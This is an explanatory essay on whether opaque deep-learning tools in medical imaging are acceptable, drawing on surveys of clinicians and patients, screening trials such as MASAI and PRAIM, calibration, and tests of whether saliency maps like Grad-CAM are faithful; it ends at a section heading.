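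Jul, Dybdahl and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Clinical Value in Relation to Implementation and Use*, surveyed 56 staff in two Danish emergency departments who use a deep learning program that draws a red box around suspected fractures. The program gives no explanation beyond the box, but 46 preferred working with it, and 38 trusted it to detect fractures correctly. The most common reasons for not using it were that the result came too late (21), that they did not trust it (14) and that they were already sure of the diagnosis (5).

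The researchers timed the results, which took 8 minutes on average and up to 23. They suspected that the hospital's image viewer caused much of this delay, because it did not show a new result until the user closed and reopened the X-ray. Fixing the viewer might remove much of the delay, which was the most common complaint, without any change to the network. Some of the 14 who lacked trust may have disliked the program's opacity, but the survey had no question about their reasons.

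One answer does suggest that staff want something they can check. When the program marked a fracture, 54 of the 56 felt more confident in their diagnosis. When it found none, only 32 felt more confident in ruling one out. Jul and colleagues found this surprising, because developers usually design such programs to miss fewer fractures, even if that means more false alarms. The difference may arise because clinicians can confirm a marked fracture by looking where the red box is, but have nothing to verify when there is no box.

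At Emory, 22 of the 57 clinicians had used AI in their work. Asked about barriers, 12 cited insufficient training, 12 cited a lack of trust in the recommendations, and seven cited disruption of their work. Among all 57, 75% would trust an AI recommendation for a stable patient on a ward, but only 44% would for a critically ill patient in intensive care. A model is equally opaque in both cases, so opacity alone cannot explain the drop, though it may worry clinicians more when a mistake could kill the patient.

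In *Radiology Staff Experiences With Integrating Artificial Intelligence Into Radiology Practice* (Nilsen, Svedberg and colleagues, 2025), 12 staff at a Swedish hospital described a tool that flags abnormalities such as blood clots in the lungs. They complained about the cost, the slow installation and software that froze. Nilsen and colleagues concluded that the black-box problem seemed relatively unimportant to the staff, who had come to trust the tool by seeing it perform reliably. One radiologist, who read the scans in parallel with the tool, said that "if it matches, you gain trust".

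Studies of users can underestimate how much opacity deters people, because they leave out clinicians and hospitals that rejected a tool for being opaque. The Swedish participants were also volunteers in a department where the radiologists themselves had pushed for AI. But experience with a tool does not always make people more positive about it. Most of the UK clinicians distrusted the ECG software they had used for years. They called it "wildly inaccurate" and "dangerous", and some had learned as students to ignore it. They mainly complained that it was wrong, though some also noted that it lacked the patient's wider context.

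### Patients' views

Patients' objections could also make a hospital hesitate to use these tools. *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* (2025) reports that 62% of 12,652 patients had a positive attitude toward facilities that use AI to assist in diagnosis. The share was 80% among those who considered themselves AI experts and 46% among those who said they knew nothing about AI. Knowledge of AI in general may therefore influence patients' attitudes too, although people who already like AI are also more likely to learn about it.

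Patients disagree about whether black boxes are acceptable. Karger (2026), in *Patients' Perspectives on the Implementation of AI in Radiological Diagnostics*, held seven focus groups with 34 German patients. Some participants did not object to a black box if it had proved its superior performance. About as many wanted someone to be able to reconstruct how the system reached its result, so that doctors could investigate a misdiagnosis and establish who was responsible. The participants were well educated and fairly keen on technology, so other patients may differ.

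Nearly all participants, whatever they thought of black boxes, wanted a doctor to make the final diagnosis. On that condition, all but three would have chosen a radiology practice that used AI if they had a suspected serious illness. Many also feared that doctors would rely too much on the software and stop forming their own opinions.

### Operators outside the clinic

There is much less evidence from pilots, air traffic controllers, plant operators and military users. Few studies have asked them, as researchers have asked radiologists, to weigh explanation against accuracy, speed and liability. The nearest comparison comes from perfusionists, the hospital staff who operate the heart-lung machine that keeps a patient alive during heart surgery. *Human-Centered design requirements for clinical decision support in cardiac surgery perfusion* (2026) describes their reactions to simulated AI recommendations.

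The perfusionists wanted recommendations to be optional and unobtrusive and to leave them in control. They preferred a decision tree to the other two kinds of explanation, a probability chart and an example of how a different input would have changed the recommendation. They also asked to see the explanations again after the operation, and one thought they could be useful in debriefings. But the researchers were comparing kinds of explanation, so the result does not show whether perfusionists would refuse a tool that had none.

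Operators of camera-guided machines may share some of these preferences. Like the emergency doctor who wanted to know less, they may have no time to read an explanation while the machine is running, and may find it more useful afterwards. But a radiologist can usually read the X-ray before accepting or rejecting the network's answer, whereas a vehicle may brake before its operator has seen what the camera recorded. Operators may therefore care more about explanation than radiologists do, or they may care mainly about being able to take over, and interviews with radiologists cannot show which.

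### How much of the reluctance is due to opacity?

Opacity probably explains some of clinicians' reluctance, but less than the support for transparency suggests. When clinicians could name several obstacles, they cited accuracy, time, training or permission more often than opacity. Opacity's share of the reluctance can't be expressed as a percentage, because the studies asked different questions and many respondents chose several answers.

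The main uncertainty is whether some complaints about accuracy are really about opacity. A radiologist who cannot see why a network flagged a scan may doubt the result and report this as distrust of its accuracy. If so, surveys that list the two separately would underestimate how often opacity is the concern. One way to distinguish the two concerns is to ask whether proof of accuracy would be enough. Most of Ketabi and colleagues' respondents were open to using an unexplained model that performed as well as radiologists, and most of the US physicians said that proof of success would encourage them. These answers suggest that many doubts about accuracy really are about accuracy. But a minority, including about half of the German patients, would still want an explanation.

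Sampling adds to the uncertainty. The 18 radiologists in Amsterdam and Zurich were volunteers at two university hospitals. Even in a random sample of that size, a count of 9 would be compatible with a share of anywhere from about 29% to 71% of all radiologists. The US survey was much larger, but it relied on residency coordinators to pass it on, and only 645 of the 4,405 programmes contacted confirmed that they had done so. Physicians interested in AI may also have been more likely to reply.

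People may also be wrong about what influences them. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), doctors chose drug doses with the help of AI recommendations, some of which came with explanations. Doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were did not correlate with whether the explanations influenced their decisions. Whether clinicians say they need explanations may therefore be a poor guide to whether explanations would affect what they do.

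## What does a deployer need to know before acting on an output?

Suppose a CNN gives a chest X-ray a score of 0.88 for pneumonia. The radiologist can accept the score, look at the image again or ignore the score. The hospital faced a similar choice when it bought the network and decided how staff should respond to high scores. Surveys record what radiologists and hospitals want to know, but they may need less than they ask for, or something they have not thought to ask for.

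### Trust, reliance and good grounds

Trust is an attitude in which a user expects a system to help when the outcome is uncertain and something is at stake. *Trust in AI-assisted health systems and AI's trust in humans* draws this idea from Luhmann, who saw trust as allowing people to take risks, and from Gambetta, who described it as a subjective probability that another party will act helpfully, or at least harmlessly.

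Reliance is behaviour, namely how far a user's decisions follow the output. People can rely on a system they do not trust. For example, the teleradiologists who felt legally vulnerable when they overrode the haemorrhage software may have followed results they doubted. People can also trust a system without relying on it, as when a fracture detector's result arrives after the patient has gone home.

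A radiologist can rely on a network too much or too little. If the network is right about 90 of 100 scans, a radiologist who accepts every result over-relies on it ten times, and one who rejects every result under-relies on it 90 times. Ideally, a radiologist would reject only the ten wrong results, which requires information about each result as well as the network's overall accuracy.

*Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care* reports that an international panel agreed that only warranted trust, meaning trust that is justified and well grounded, should be promoted. Two radiologists may feel equally confident in a network, one because of an impressive sales demonstration and the other because her department checks its results against biopsies every month, but only the second would find out if the network got worse.

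Clinicians commonly gain confidence in a system by trying a few cases. Anna Goldenberg, a scientist at the SickKids Research Institute in Toronto, said in Undark's *Unpacking the Black Box in Artificial Intelligence for Medicine* that doctors will "throw some cases against the system" and then decide whether they trust it. This is sensible but proves little, because a system that gets 20 out of 20 cases right could still have an error rate of nearly 14%.

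*Physicians' required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings*, a systematic review, reports a proposal to use the word "confidence" instead of "trust". Confidence is the belief that what has happened once will happen again, while trust is the belief that someone will act in one's interest. The proposal suits software, which has no intentions towards a patient. But past success is a good guide only if the next patient resembles the earlier ones.

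A deployer may therefore want to know four things about an output:

- how often the network is right on cases like these
- how sure the output is for this image
- whether this image belongs to the kind of case on which developers tested the network
- what the output rests on

Opacity mainly prevents a deployer from knowing the last of these. Testing can provide at least part of the other three, even if nobody can read the network's parameters.

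### Why accuracy figures do not settle what to do

Suppose a network has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 90%. One hospital uses it to screen people without symptoms, of whom 1% have the disease. Another uses it in a specialist clinic, where 30% of patients have it. Each hospital examines 10,000 people.

| | Screening, 1% ill | Specialist clinic, 30% ill |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 100 | 3,000 |
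| Correct positive results | 90 | 2,700 |
| False alarms | 990 | 700 |
| Chance that a positive result is right | 8% | 79% |
| Chance that a negative result is wrong | 0.1% | 4.5% |

The network is the same in both places, but in the screening programme healthy people are so numerous that a tenth of them far outnumber the patients who are ill. With prevalence p, the chance that a positive result is right is

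(sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

The positive predictive value is the probability that a patient with a positive result has the disease. A positive result multiplies the odds of disease by sensitivity / (1 − specificity). When this ratio is 9, odds of 1 to 99 become 9 to 99, a probability of 8%, and odds of 30 to 70 become 270 to 70, a probability of 79%.

The calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same across settings, but they often don't. Patients in a specialist clinic tend to have more advanced disease, which is easier to see, so sensitivity measured there may be higher than it would be in screening.

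To decide whether to act on a positive result, a clinician needs both the right predictive value and a comparison of the benefit of a correct decision with the harm of a wrong one. If acting on a true positive brings a benefit B and acting on a false positive does harm H, acting is worthwhile when the chance of disease is above H / (H + B). For a second scan, the benefit of catching a cancer may be 20 times the harm of a needless appointment, which puts the threshold at about 5%. After a positive result from the screening programme, the chance of disease is above that threshold but far below the 33% threshold for an operation whose benefit is only twice its harm.

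These weights are value judgements, and patients may disagree about them. A network that outputs only "recall" or "do not recall" has a built-in cut-off, and whoever chose it made the judgement for everyone.

### How sure is the output?

A network is calibrated if its scores can be read as probabilities, so that about 90% of the images that score about 0.9 show the disease. Developers can check this by grouping test images with similar scores and counting how many in each group show the disease. If 200 X-rays score about 0.9 and only 140 of them (70%) show pneumonia, the network is overconfident in that range.

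One remedy is temperature scaling, in which developers divide the score z by a fixed number before applying the sigmoid function. For example, a z of 2.2 gives an output of 0.90, but dividing it by 2.6 reduces it to 0.85, which gives an output of 0.70. Developers don't need to understand the network to choose the divisor. They pick the one that makes outputs best match observed frequencies on images kept out of training. Because every image's score is divided by the same number, the ranking of the images and the AUC stay the same.

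Calibration can fail when a network is used in a new place. If the specialist clinic's network correctly outputs 0.79 for an image, the right output for an image with equally strong signs in the screening programme is 0.08, because the disease is much rarer there. A hospital that knows its own prevalence can convert the outputs, much as Kina and Petersen did for X-rays with and without chest drains.

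Well-calibrated outputs can still be useless. If 1% of the people in a screening programme have the disease, a model that gives everyone a score of 0.01 is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help identify who is ill. A network may also be calibrated on average while being overconfident about portable X-rays and underconfident about the rest.

Many products do not output a probability. Transpara, a commercial CNN-based system for mammograms, gives each examination a score from 1 to 10. Its developers set the scale so that about a tenth of examinations receive each score, according to Lång, Josefsson and colleagues' interim report on a large Swedish trial, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. A score of 10 therefore means that an examination is in the riskiest tenth, not that cancer is nearly certain.

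In the trial, about 51 of every 10,000 women screened without AI had a cancer detected at screening, and about 18 had one diagnosed before the next round. In earlier studies, 87–90% of women with screen-detected cancers and 45% of those diagnosed between rounds had a score of 10. Combining these figures gives a rough estimate of 53 cancers among the 1,000 women with the top score (5%) and 16 among the other 9,000 (0.2%). The top score is a good reason to look more closely, but about 19 of 20 women who receive it have no cancer.

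### Is this image like the ones in the tests?

A CNN produces an output for any grid of numbers of the right size. A pneumonia network will give a score to an X-ray of a knee or a photograph of a cat, because it doesn't measure how far an image lies from the training data. That score may even be close to 0 or 1. In a ReLU network without biases, doubling every pixel value adds no evidence of pneumonia, but it doubles z, the input to the final sigmoid, and so raises an output of 0.88 to 0.98.

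Developers can add a separate check for unfamiliar inputs. In a simple version, they run the training images through ResNet-50 and record the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each of the 2,048 averages that feed its final score. For a new image with averages a, they calculate

d² = Σ ((aᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ)²

An ordinary image gives a total of about 2,048, since each term is about 1 on average. An image whose averages all lie two standard deviations from the mean gives 8,192. The program can then withhold its score and send the image to a person. If developers set the cut-off so that 95% of ordinary images pass, one ordinary image in 20 will cause a false alarm.

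Checking whether an input resembles the training data can catch a wrong body part, a new scanner or a faulty resizing step. It helps much less with shortcuts, because the features they depend on are common in the training data. A network that relies on chest drains to detect collapsed lungs was trained on many X-rays with and without drains, so an X-ray of a collapsed lung with no drain will probably pass the check and still get the wrong score.

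Some differences do not appear in the images. The screening programme and the specialist clinic could use identical scanners and produce similar images, and only their records would show that disease is 30 times as common in one of them. Staff therefore also need to compare their patients, equipment and purpose with those in the published tests.

### The argument that tested performance is enough

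Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without understanding how it relieves pain, and after half a century of using lithium to stabilise mood, they are still unsure why it works. The philosopher Alex John London uses both examples to defend opaque medical AI. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, set out his case before replying to it. In outline, the argument is:

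1. A doctor may act on a method if there is good evidence that it works well enough for patients like this one.
2. That evidence can come from testing the method's results, without any knowledge of how it works, as it did for aspirin and lithium.
3. Researchers can test an opaque network in the same way.
4. If a hospital chooses a less accurate network because people can read it, more patients will have a missed disease or a needless test.
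5. Unless readability brings patients some benefit that makes up for this, the hospital should choose the more accurate network.

London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice". The history of medicine offers support for the second step beyond the two drugs. Surgeons long removed the whole breast and the muscle beneath it because they believed that taking out more tissue would prevent cancer from returning. They could explain their reasoning, but trials later showed that patients lived just as long after smaller operations. The fourth step is more open to doubt, because the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin denies that readable models have to be less accurate.

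*Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) defends a related view called computational reliabilism. On this view, a doctor is justified in believing an algorithm's result if the algorithm is reliable, and evidence of its reliability can come from outside the algorithm, for example from test results or a record of past use.

They also argue that explanations are no substitute. If a second program produces a heatmap or a decision tree to explain the first, the doctor has to trust that it describes the first correctly, and the second program may be just as opaque. A third program to explain the second would have the same problem. This is a good argument against accepting an explanation because it looks convincing, but it does not apply to a model like CURB-65, which a doctor can follow without a second program.

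Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, whom Hatherley and colleagues cite, reached a similar practical conclusion in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021). They considered existing explanation methods too unreliable for decisions about individual patients and recommended thorough validation instead. Regina Barzilay, an MIT computer scientist who helped build a network that predicts breast cancer risk, likewise told Undark that the black-box problem would not be the main obstacle to adoption once there was clear evidence of how well the systems work.

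Durán and Jongsma make a weaker claim than London. They hold that a reliable result can justify a belief, such as that a patient has cancer, but cannot by itself justify an action. The doctor still has to consider what is desirable for the patient. In the terms used above, reliability can supply the chance of disease, but not the benefit or the harm.

### Does the comparison with drugs hold?

*We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues, 2021), a reply to Durán and Jongsma, points out that the mechanism of aspirin stays constant, while many algorithms change as they receive new data. The world around an algorithm can change too. In the paper's example, a toxic factory makes severe cancer more likely among patients from a certain postal district, and a network correctly learns this association. Five years later the factory has closed, and the network now overestimates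 the severity of those patients' cancers. Some of them have needless operations, and nobody notices, because doctors can't tell whether a tumour they have removed would have been harmless.

Manufacturers also replace the networks. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared two versions of a commercial mammography system on the same screening data. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had detected at screening, compared with 87.1% for the older one. For cancers diagnosed between screening rounds, the two versions were almost equal, at 44.5% and 45.0%. The change was an improvement here, but a hospital that buys the newer version gets a different network from the one tested in earlier trials.

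This reply qualifies the argument more than it refutes it, by adding to the first step the condition that the tests must still apply. Accuracy can fall at a new hospital, as the pneumonia network's did in Indiana, and the natural response is to test there and keep testing. Véliz and colleagues themselves say that only randomised trials would reveal the overtreatment in their example. Explanations could still save time. A hospital that knew its network used the postal district would know to check the network when the factory closed, instead of waiting for errors to show up.

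Hatherley and colleagues argue that an accurate system doesn't necessarily benefit patients, because a doctor may ignore or misunderstand a correct output. They cite research on algorithm aversion, in which people reject a system's advice even after seeing it perform well. They note that experts are especially prone to this and that it is more common when a system seems opaque. A less accurate network that doctors understand could therefore help more patients than a more accurate one that they distrust. In that case, always preferring the more accurate network could lead to avoidable deaths.

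How often this happens is an empirical question. Ketabi and colleagues' survey of radiologists suggests the aversion may be weaker where there is good evidence of performance. But Hatherley and colleagues are right that testing the network alone cannot answer that question. Researchers have to test doctors and the network together and measure patient outcomes.

Other replies would hold even if outcomes were excellent. *The Three Ghosts of Medical AI* (Quinn, Jacobs and colleagues, 2020) argues that a decision given without reasons leaves patient and doctor with nothing to discuss. A human specialist can justify a recommendation, hear an objection and perhaps revise the recommendation. Without a justification, a patient may also lack the information needed for informed consent. Véliz and colleagues add that a recommendation for chemotherapy may contain hidden assumptions about how much pain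 a longer life is worth, which the patient cannot reject without knowing about them.

These objections are strongest for treatment recommendations. When a network instead detects a mass in a mammogram, a radiologist can look at the image and disagree. The radiologist can also give the patient a reason for the recall without understanding the network, for instance that about one in four women recalled after such a result turns out to have cancer. This justifies the recall, although it doesn't explain why the network flagged her mammogram.

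Patients may not insist on more than proven performance. Hatherley and colleagues mention a study with citizens' juries in which participants were less likely to put interpretability above accuracy in healthcare than in other settings. But Karger's focus groups were more evenly divided, so a hospital that relies on performance alone will still have patients who object.

### MASAI: outcomes with a partial explanation

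The Swedish trial that used Transpara, MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), comes close to the test that Hatherley and colleagues ask for. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with AI support or to the usual reading by two radiologists, then counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next round or within two years. These cancers are often aggressive, and screening is meant to keep their number as low as possible.

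One radiologist read each examination that Transpara scored from 1 to 9, and two read each examination scored 10. The readers could always see the score. For scores of 8 to 10, they first read the mammogram unaided and could then display marks on suspicious calcifications and soft-tissue lesions, each with its own risk score. Lång and colleagues instructed readers to recall women whose examinations were in the highest-risk 1% unless the alarm was obviously false. Readers therefore relied on Transpara partly because they were following the protocol, whatever they thought of the software.

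Lång and colleagues reported on the first 80,033 women in the trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gave the final results for the whole trial.

| Measure | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected at screening, per 1,000 women (interim) | 6.1 | 5.1 |
| Share of recalled women who had cancer (interim) | 28.3% | 24.8% |
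| Readings by radiologists (interim) | 46,345 | 83,231 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women (final) | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (final) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (final) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial mainly aimed to show that AI support would not increase interval cancers by more than 20%. There were 12% fewer with AI support (82 against 93), but the confidence interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial therefore narrowly met its aim but did not prove that AI support reduces interval cancers. The gain in sensitivity is better established, and AI support also reduced reading by 44%.

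Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports a 29% increase in cancers detected at screening. Together with the sensitivities, this implies that screening detected about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, a difference of 76, while interval cancers fell by only 11. Some of the other 65 or so might otherwise have been found at the next screening. Others might never have caused harm, so detecting them would have led to needless treatment. The trial has not yet shown how many were of each kind, or whether fewer women die.

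MASAI shows that radiologists can work well with a CNN whose reasons nobody can read, but it does not show that they could do so with the score alone. The marks showed them where to look, and they could check each one against their own reading. No group saw the score without the marks, so nobody knows how much of the benefit depended on this partial explanation. All the radiologists also worked at one unit, with mammography machines from one manufacturer.

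The evidence was enough for many deployers. Lund University says many Swedish regions have already begun using AI in breast screening. England is gathering more evidence first, with a trial of nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

### PRAIM: a system that can stay silent

The German PRAIM study tested a different way of presenting outputs. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) followed 461,818 women at 12 sites, with mammography machines from five manufacturers. Vara MG, a system that combines several CNNs, tagged 56.7% of examinations as normal and about 1.5% as highly suspicious. It gave no prediction for the rest, where its confidence was low.

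Radiologists could see the normal tag in their worklist. They saw a suspicious prediction only after judging the examination unsuspicious themselves. An alert then marked the suspicious area and prompted them to look again. The alert came late so that it would not influence their first judgement.

In the AI group, this alert appeared for 2,233 women. Radiologists accepted it 1,077 times and rejected it 1,156 times, and the accepted alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Radiologists could contest the alert because it pointed to a place in the image. Only later follow-up can show whether the rejections were right.

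A tag marking an examination as normal gives radiologists nothing comparable to check. They spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations with the tag and 30 seconds on those without a prediction. They still found 20 cancers among the 154,891 examinations tagged normal in the AI group. That count excludes cancers that both the network and the radiologists missed, so it cannot be used to judge how safe the tag is.

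After statistical adjustment, radiologists using AI detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women. About 60% of the additional cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that does not always become invasive, and the increase in invasive cancers could have been due to chance.

The adjustment matters because PRAIM was not randomised. Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI viewer, and some used it for examinations tagged as normal and switched to other software for the rest. Without adjustment, the rates were 6.4 and 6.0. Eisemann and colleagues checked their method in several ways, but MASAI's random allocation makes its results easier to trust. PRAIM's strength is its variety of sites, machines and readers, which makes another hospital's cases more likely to resemble those in the study.

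Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations tagged as normal. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and recalls 15% lower. In that scenario an opaque network would begin to make final decisions, which the study did not test in practice.

### Acting when there is nothing to check

ScreenTrustMRI, a trial published in December 2026, studied women with normal mammograms whom an AI system rated at high risk of breast cancer. Their radiologists had seen nothing suspicious, so they could not confirm the risk by looking again. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports that women who had an additional MRI scan had a rate of "early detection failure" more than five times lower. The result supports offering MRI to women the system selects, but it does not by itself show that the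 system selects them better than a simpler method would.

The autonomous system IDx-DR screens for diabetic retinopathy, a retinal disease that can cause blindness. Clinic staff photograph the patient's eyes, and the software reports either that the patient has more than mild disease and should see a specialist, or that the patient should be retested in a year. No eye doctor reviews the result before the patient receives it.

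*Pivotal Trial of an Autonomous AI-Based Diagnostic System* (Abràmoff et al., 2018) tested IDx-DR on 900 people with diabetes at primary care clinics. The system had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%, measured against expert graders who had more detailed images. It gave a result for 96.1% of participants and rejected the others' photographs as inadequate, a simple check of whether an input is fit for use.

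With these figures, if 20% of patients have the disease, about 70% of referrals are correct, but if 5% have it, only 33% are. About one patient in eight with the disease receives a negative result, and the clinic staff cannot tell which one. Unlike MASAI, the trial measured agreement with experts and did not follow patients to see whether fewer lost their sight.

IDx-DR is therefore the better test of whether people will act on a verdict given without an explanation, while MASAI is the better test of whether acting on a CNN's output helps patients. IDx-DR's verdict is easier to accept than a recommendation for surgery based on the same evidence would be, because it leaves much more room to correct a mistake. A wrong referral leads to an unnecessary visit to a specialist, who examines the eyes again. A patient whose disease is missed has another chance of detection a year later, though some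 may lose sight in the meantime.

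## Do heatmaps show what the network used?

Heatmaps helped researchers notice the metal tokens that revealed which hospital pneumonia X-rays came from. But researchers could also produce heatmaps for a network that predicted from a knee X-ray whether someone avoided beans. A heatmap, or saliency map, is a post-hoc explanation that a separate method produces after the network has been trained, so it can misrepresent the network. A radiologist who has only the X-ray, the score and the map cannot easily tell when it does.

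### From gradients to Grad-CAM

The simplest saliency map uses the gradient of the score. For each pixel xᵢ, a program calculates

∂z/∂xᵢ

which is the rate at which the score z would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. It then colours the pixel according to the size of the result. In a ReLU network, these gradients are the 50,176 weights that apply to one particular X-ray.

A gradient describes only the effect of small changes. Suppose a network computes y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). The output rises with x until x reaches 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so the map leaves this input blank, although setting x to 0 would drop the output to 0. A later method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a path from a baseline, typically a black image, to the real image, and multiplies the average by the change in the input. Between x = 0 and x = 2, the gradient is 1 for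 the first half of the path and 0 for the second, which gives 0.5 × 2 = 1, the same as the change in the output. But with a black baseline, a black pixel always gets zero. This is a problem for pneumothorax, because the air around a collapsed lung looks nearly black on an X-ray.

Gradient-weighted class activation mapping, or Grad-CAM, is very common in radiology research. It usually works on the feature maps from the last convolutional layer instead of on the pixels:

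1. Calculate the gradient of the score with respect to every value in every feature map.
2. Average the gradients over each map A^k, which has h × w values, to get one weight per map: α_k = (1/hw) Σ ∂z/∂A^k_ij.
3. Multiply each map by its weight and add up the results position by position.
4. Replace negative totals with 0, so that the heatmap is ReLU(Σ α_k A^k), and enlarge it to the size of the image.

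Suppose a small network ends with two feature maps of 2 × 2 values. It averages each map, multiplies the averages by 2 and −1, and adds the results to get the score, with a bias of zero. Each value in map 1 counts for a quarter of the map's average, so the score's gradient with respect to it is 2/4 = 0.5. In map 2 each gradient is −1/4 = −0.25. The weights are therefore 0.5 and −0.25.

| Position | Map 1 | Map 2 | Weighted sum | Heatmap |
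|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Top right | 0 | 4 | −1 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 2 | 8 | −1 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The heatmap is bright in the top left and faint in the bottom right. The weighted sums add up to 0.5, which is also the network's score (2 × 2 − 1 × 3.5). Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) explain in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* that in any network that ends this way, the full map is the score, minus its bias, spread over the image. The map is therefore not an independent check on the decision.

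The last step also hides the 2 units of evidence against the disease. The heatmap shows only the 2.5 units for it, so it would look the same if the score were 2.5 instead of 0.5. Software often rescales each map so that its highest value has the brightest colour, which can make even a weak map look striking.

Grad-CAM maps are also coarse. ResNet-50's last feature maps have 7 × 7 values, and each value covers a square of 32 × 32 pixels in the enlarged map. A small nodule can fit inside one square. Each value also depends on pixels well outside its square, so a square may be bright because of something next to it.

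### Faithful and plausible maps

An explanation is faithful if it correctly states what the network used, and plausible if it looks right to a person. If a network detects collapsed lungs from patients' chest drains, a heatmap that highlights the drain is faithful but will look wrong to a radiologist, whereas one that highlights the edge of the lung is plausible but unfaithful.

Even a faithful map shows only which area affected the score, not which feature in that area did. A chest drain usually lies over the lung on an X-ray, so a network that relies entirely on drains could produce maps centred on the lung. In *From Explainable to Explained AI*, Schirris, Marcus and colleagues (2025) therefore call Grad-CAM a measurement rather than an explanation. They compare it to the first microscope images of mitochondria, which showed a striped shape inside the cell but not that it produced energy.

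### Do the maps depend on what the network learned?

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) ran an early test of heatmaps that did not require judging where a map should point. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the last to the first, and checked whether the maps changed. A map that stays the same cannot depend on anything the network learned.

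The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed when random weights replaced the trained ones. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, gave almost the same maps with random weights as with trained ones. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, because the method multiplies the gradients by the image. Some of the maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that involves no training.

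Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the training images. These networks could only guess the labels of new images. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten zero, and a viewer could have taken the map for a sensible explanation.

Results for one network may not apply to another. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) ran the weight test on networks that draw boxes around people and other objects, which are closer to what an operator of a camera-guided machine would use. The heatmaps changed more for some networks than for others, so the paper recommends testing every combination of network and method.

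Passing the weight test shows only that a map depends on the network's parameters in some way. In Chapagai and colleagues' study, randomising the last layer of a DenseNet-121 reduced the correlation between Grad-CAM maps made before and after the change to 0.03. The maps clearly depended on what the network had learned, but they were of little use for finding its mistakes.

### Do the maps agree with radiologists?

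Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, tested eight heatmap methods on medical images. Besides randomising weights, they checked whether the maps located abnormalities and whether separately trained networks produced similar maps. Several methods failed some of these tests. They recommended locating abnormalities with a network trained to outline or box them.

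Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, compared seven saliency methods with radiologists on ten findings. Two radiologists drew reference outlines of each finding, and a separate group of radiologists did the same task to provide a human benchmark. Grad-CAM was generally the best method, but it overlapped with the reference outlines 26.6% less than the benchmark radiologists did. Its brightest point fell inside the reference outline 29.4% less often than the point they chose. It did worst on findings that were small, had complicated shapes, or appeared in several places.

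For tubes, pacemakers and other devices, the network had an AUC of 0.969, but the brightest point hit the device only 35.7% of the time. The coarse grid may partly explain this, since a tube is much narrower than one grid square. Grad-CAM overlapped with the outlines more than the benchmark radiologists did on two findings, atelectasis (collapse of part of a lung) and consolidation (filling of the air spaces). Its lead was larger on consolidation, at 56.1%.

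These comparisons measure plausibility. If a network relies on a token in the corner, a perfectly faithful map will miss the lung and score badly. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that when the network and the map disagreed with the radiologists, they could not tell which was at fault.

More recent maps still locate findings less accurately than radiologists do. In Chapagai and colleagues' study, the brightest point of DenseNet-121's map fell inside the radiologists' outline for 57.5% of findings, compared with 88.8% for the point other radiologists chose. Results can be much worse on 3D scans. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist rated 150 Grad-CAM maps from a 3D ResNet. Only 37 highlighted the slice with the lesion, and none pointed accurately to the lesion's core.

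Larger networks do not reliably produce better heatmaps either. Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, compared nine CNNs and two vision transformers, ranging from 6.9 million to 302.8 million parameters. They applied five heatmap methods to photographs of pets and to chest X-rays of COVID-19 and pneumothorax, and measured how well the maps matched outlines drawn by experts. They ran 90 tests of whether size made a difference within a family of networks. The largest network did best in 11, smaller networks matched or beat it in 31, and the other 48 found no significant difference. Most of the differences were small.

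On pneumothorax, the networks achieved AUCs of 0.77 to 0.87, but their maps barely overlapped the outlines. For each map, Cedro and Chlebus took as many of the brightest pixels as the outline contained and measured what share lay inside it. The averages ranged from 0.9% to 3.3%. Randomly chosen pixels would have scored about 1.4%, the average share of the image that the outlines cover. The experiment cannot show whether the networks relied on something else, such as drains, or whether the maps narrowly missed a small target, since a map that is off by a centimetre also scores zero.

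### Does removing the highlighted area change the score?

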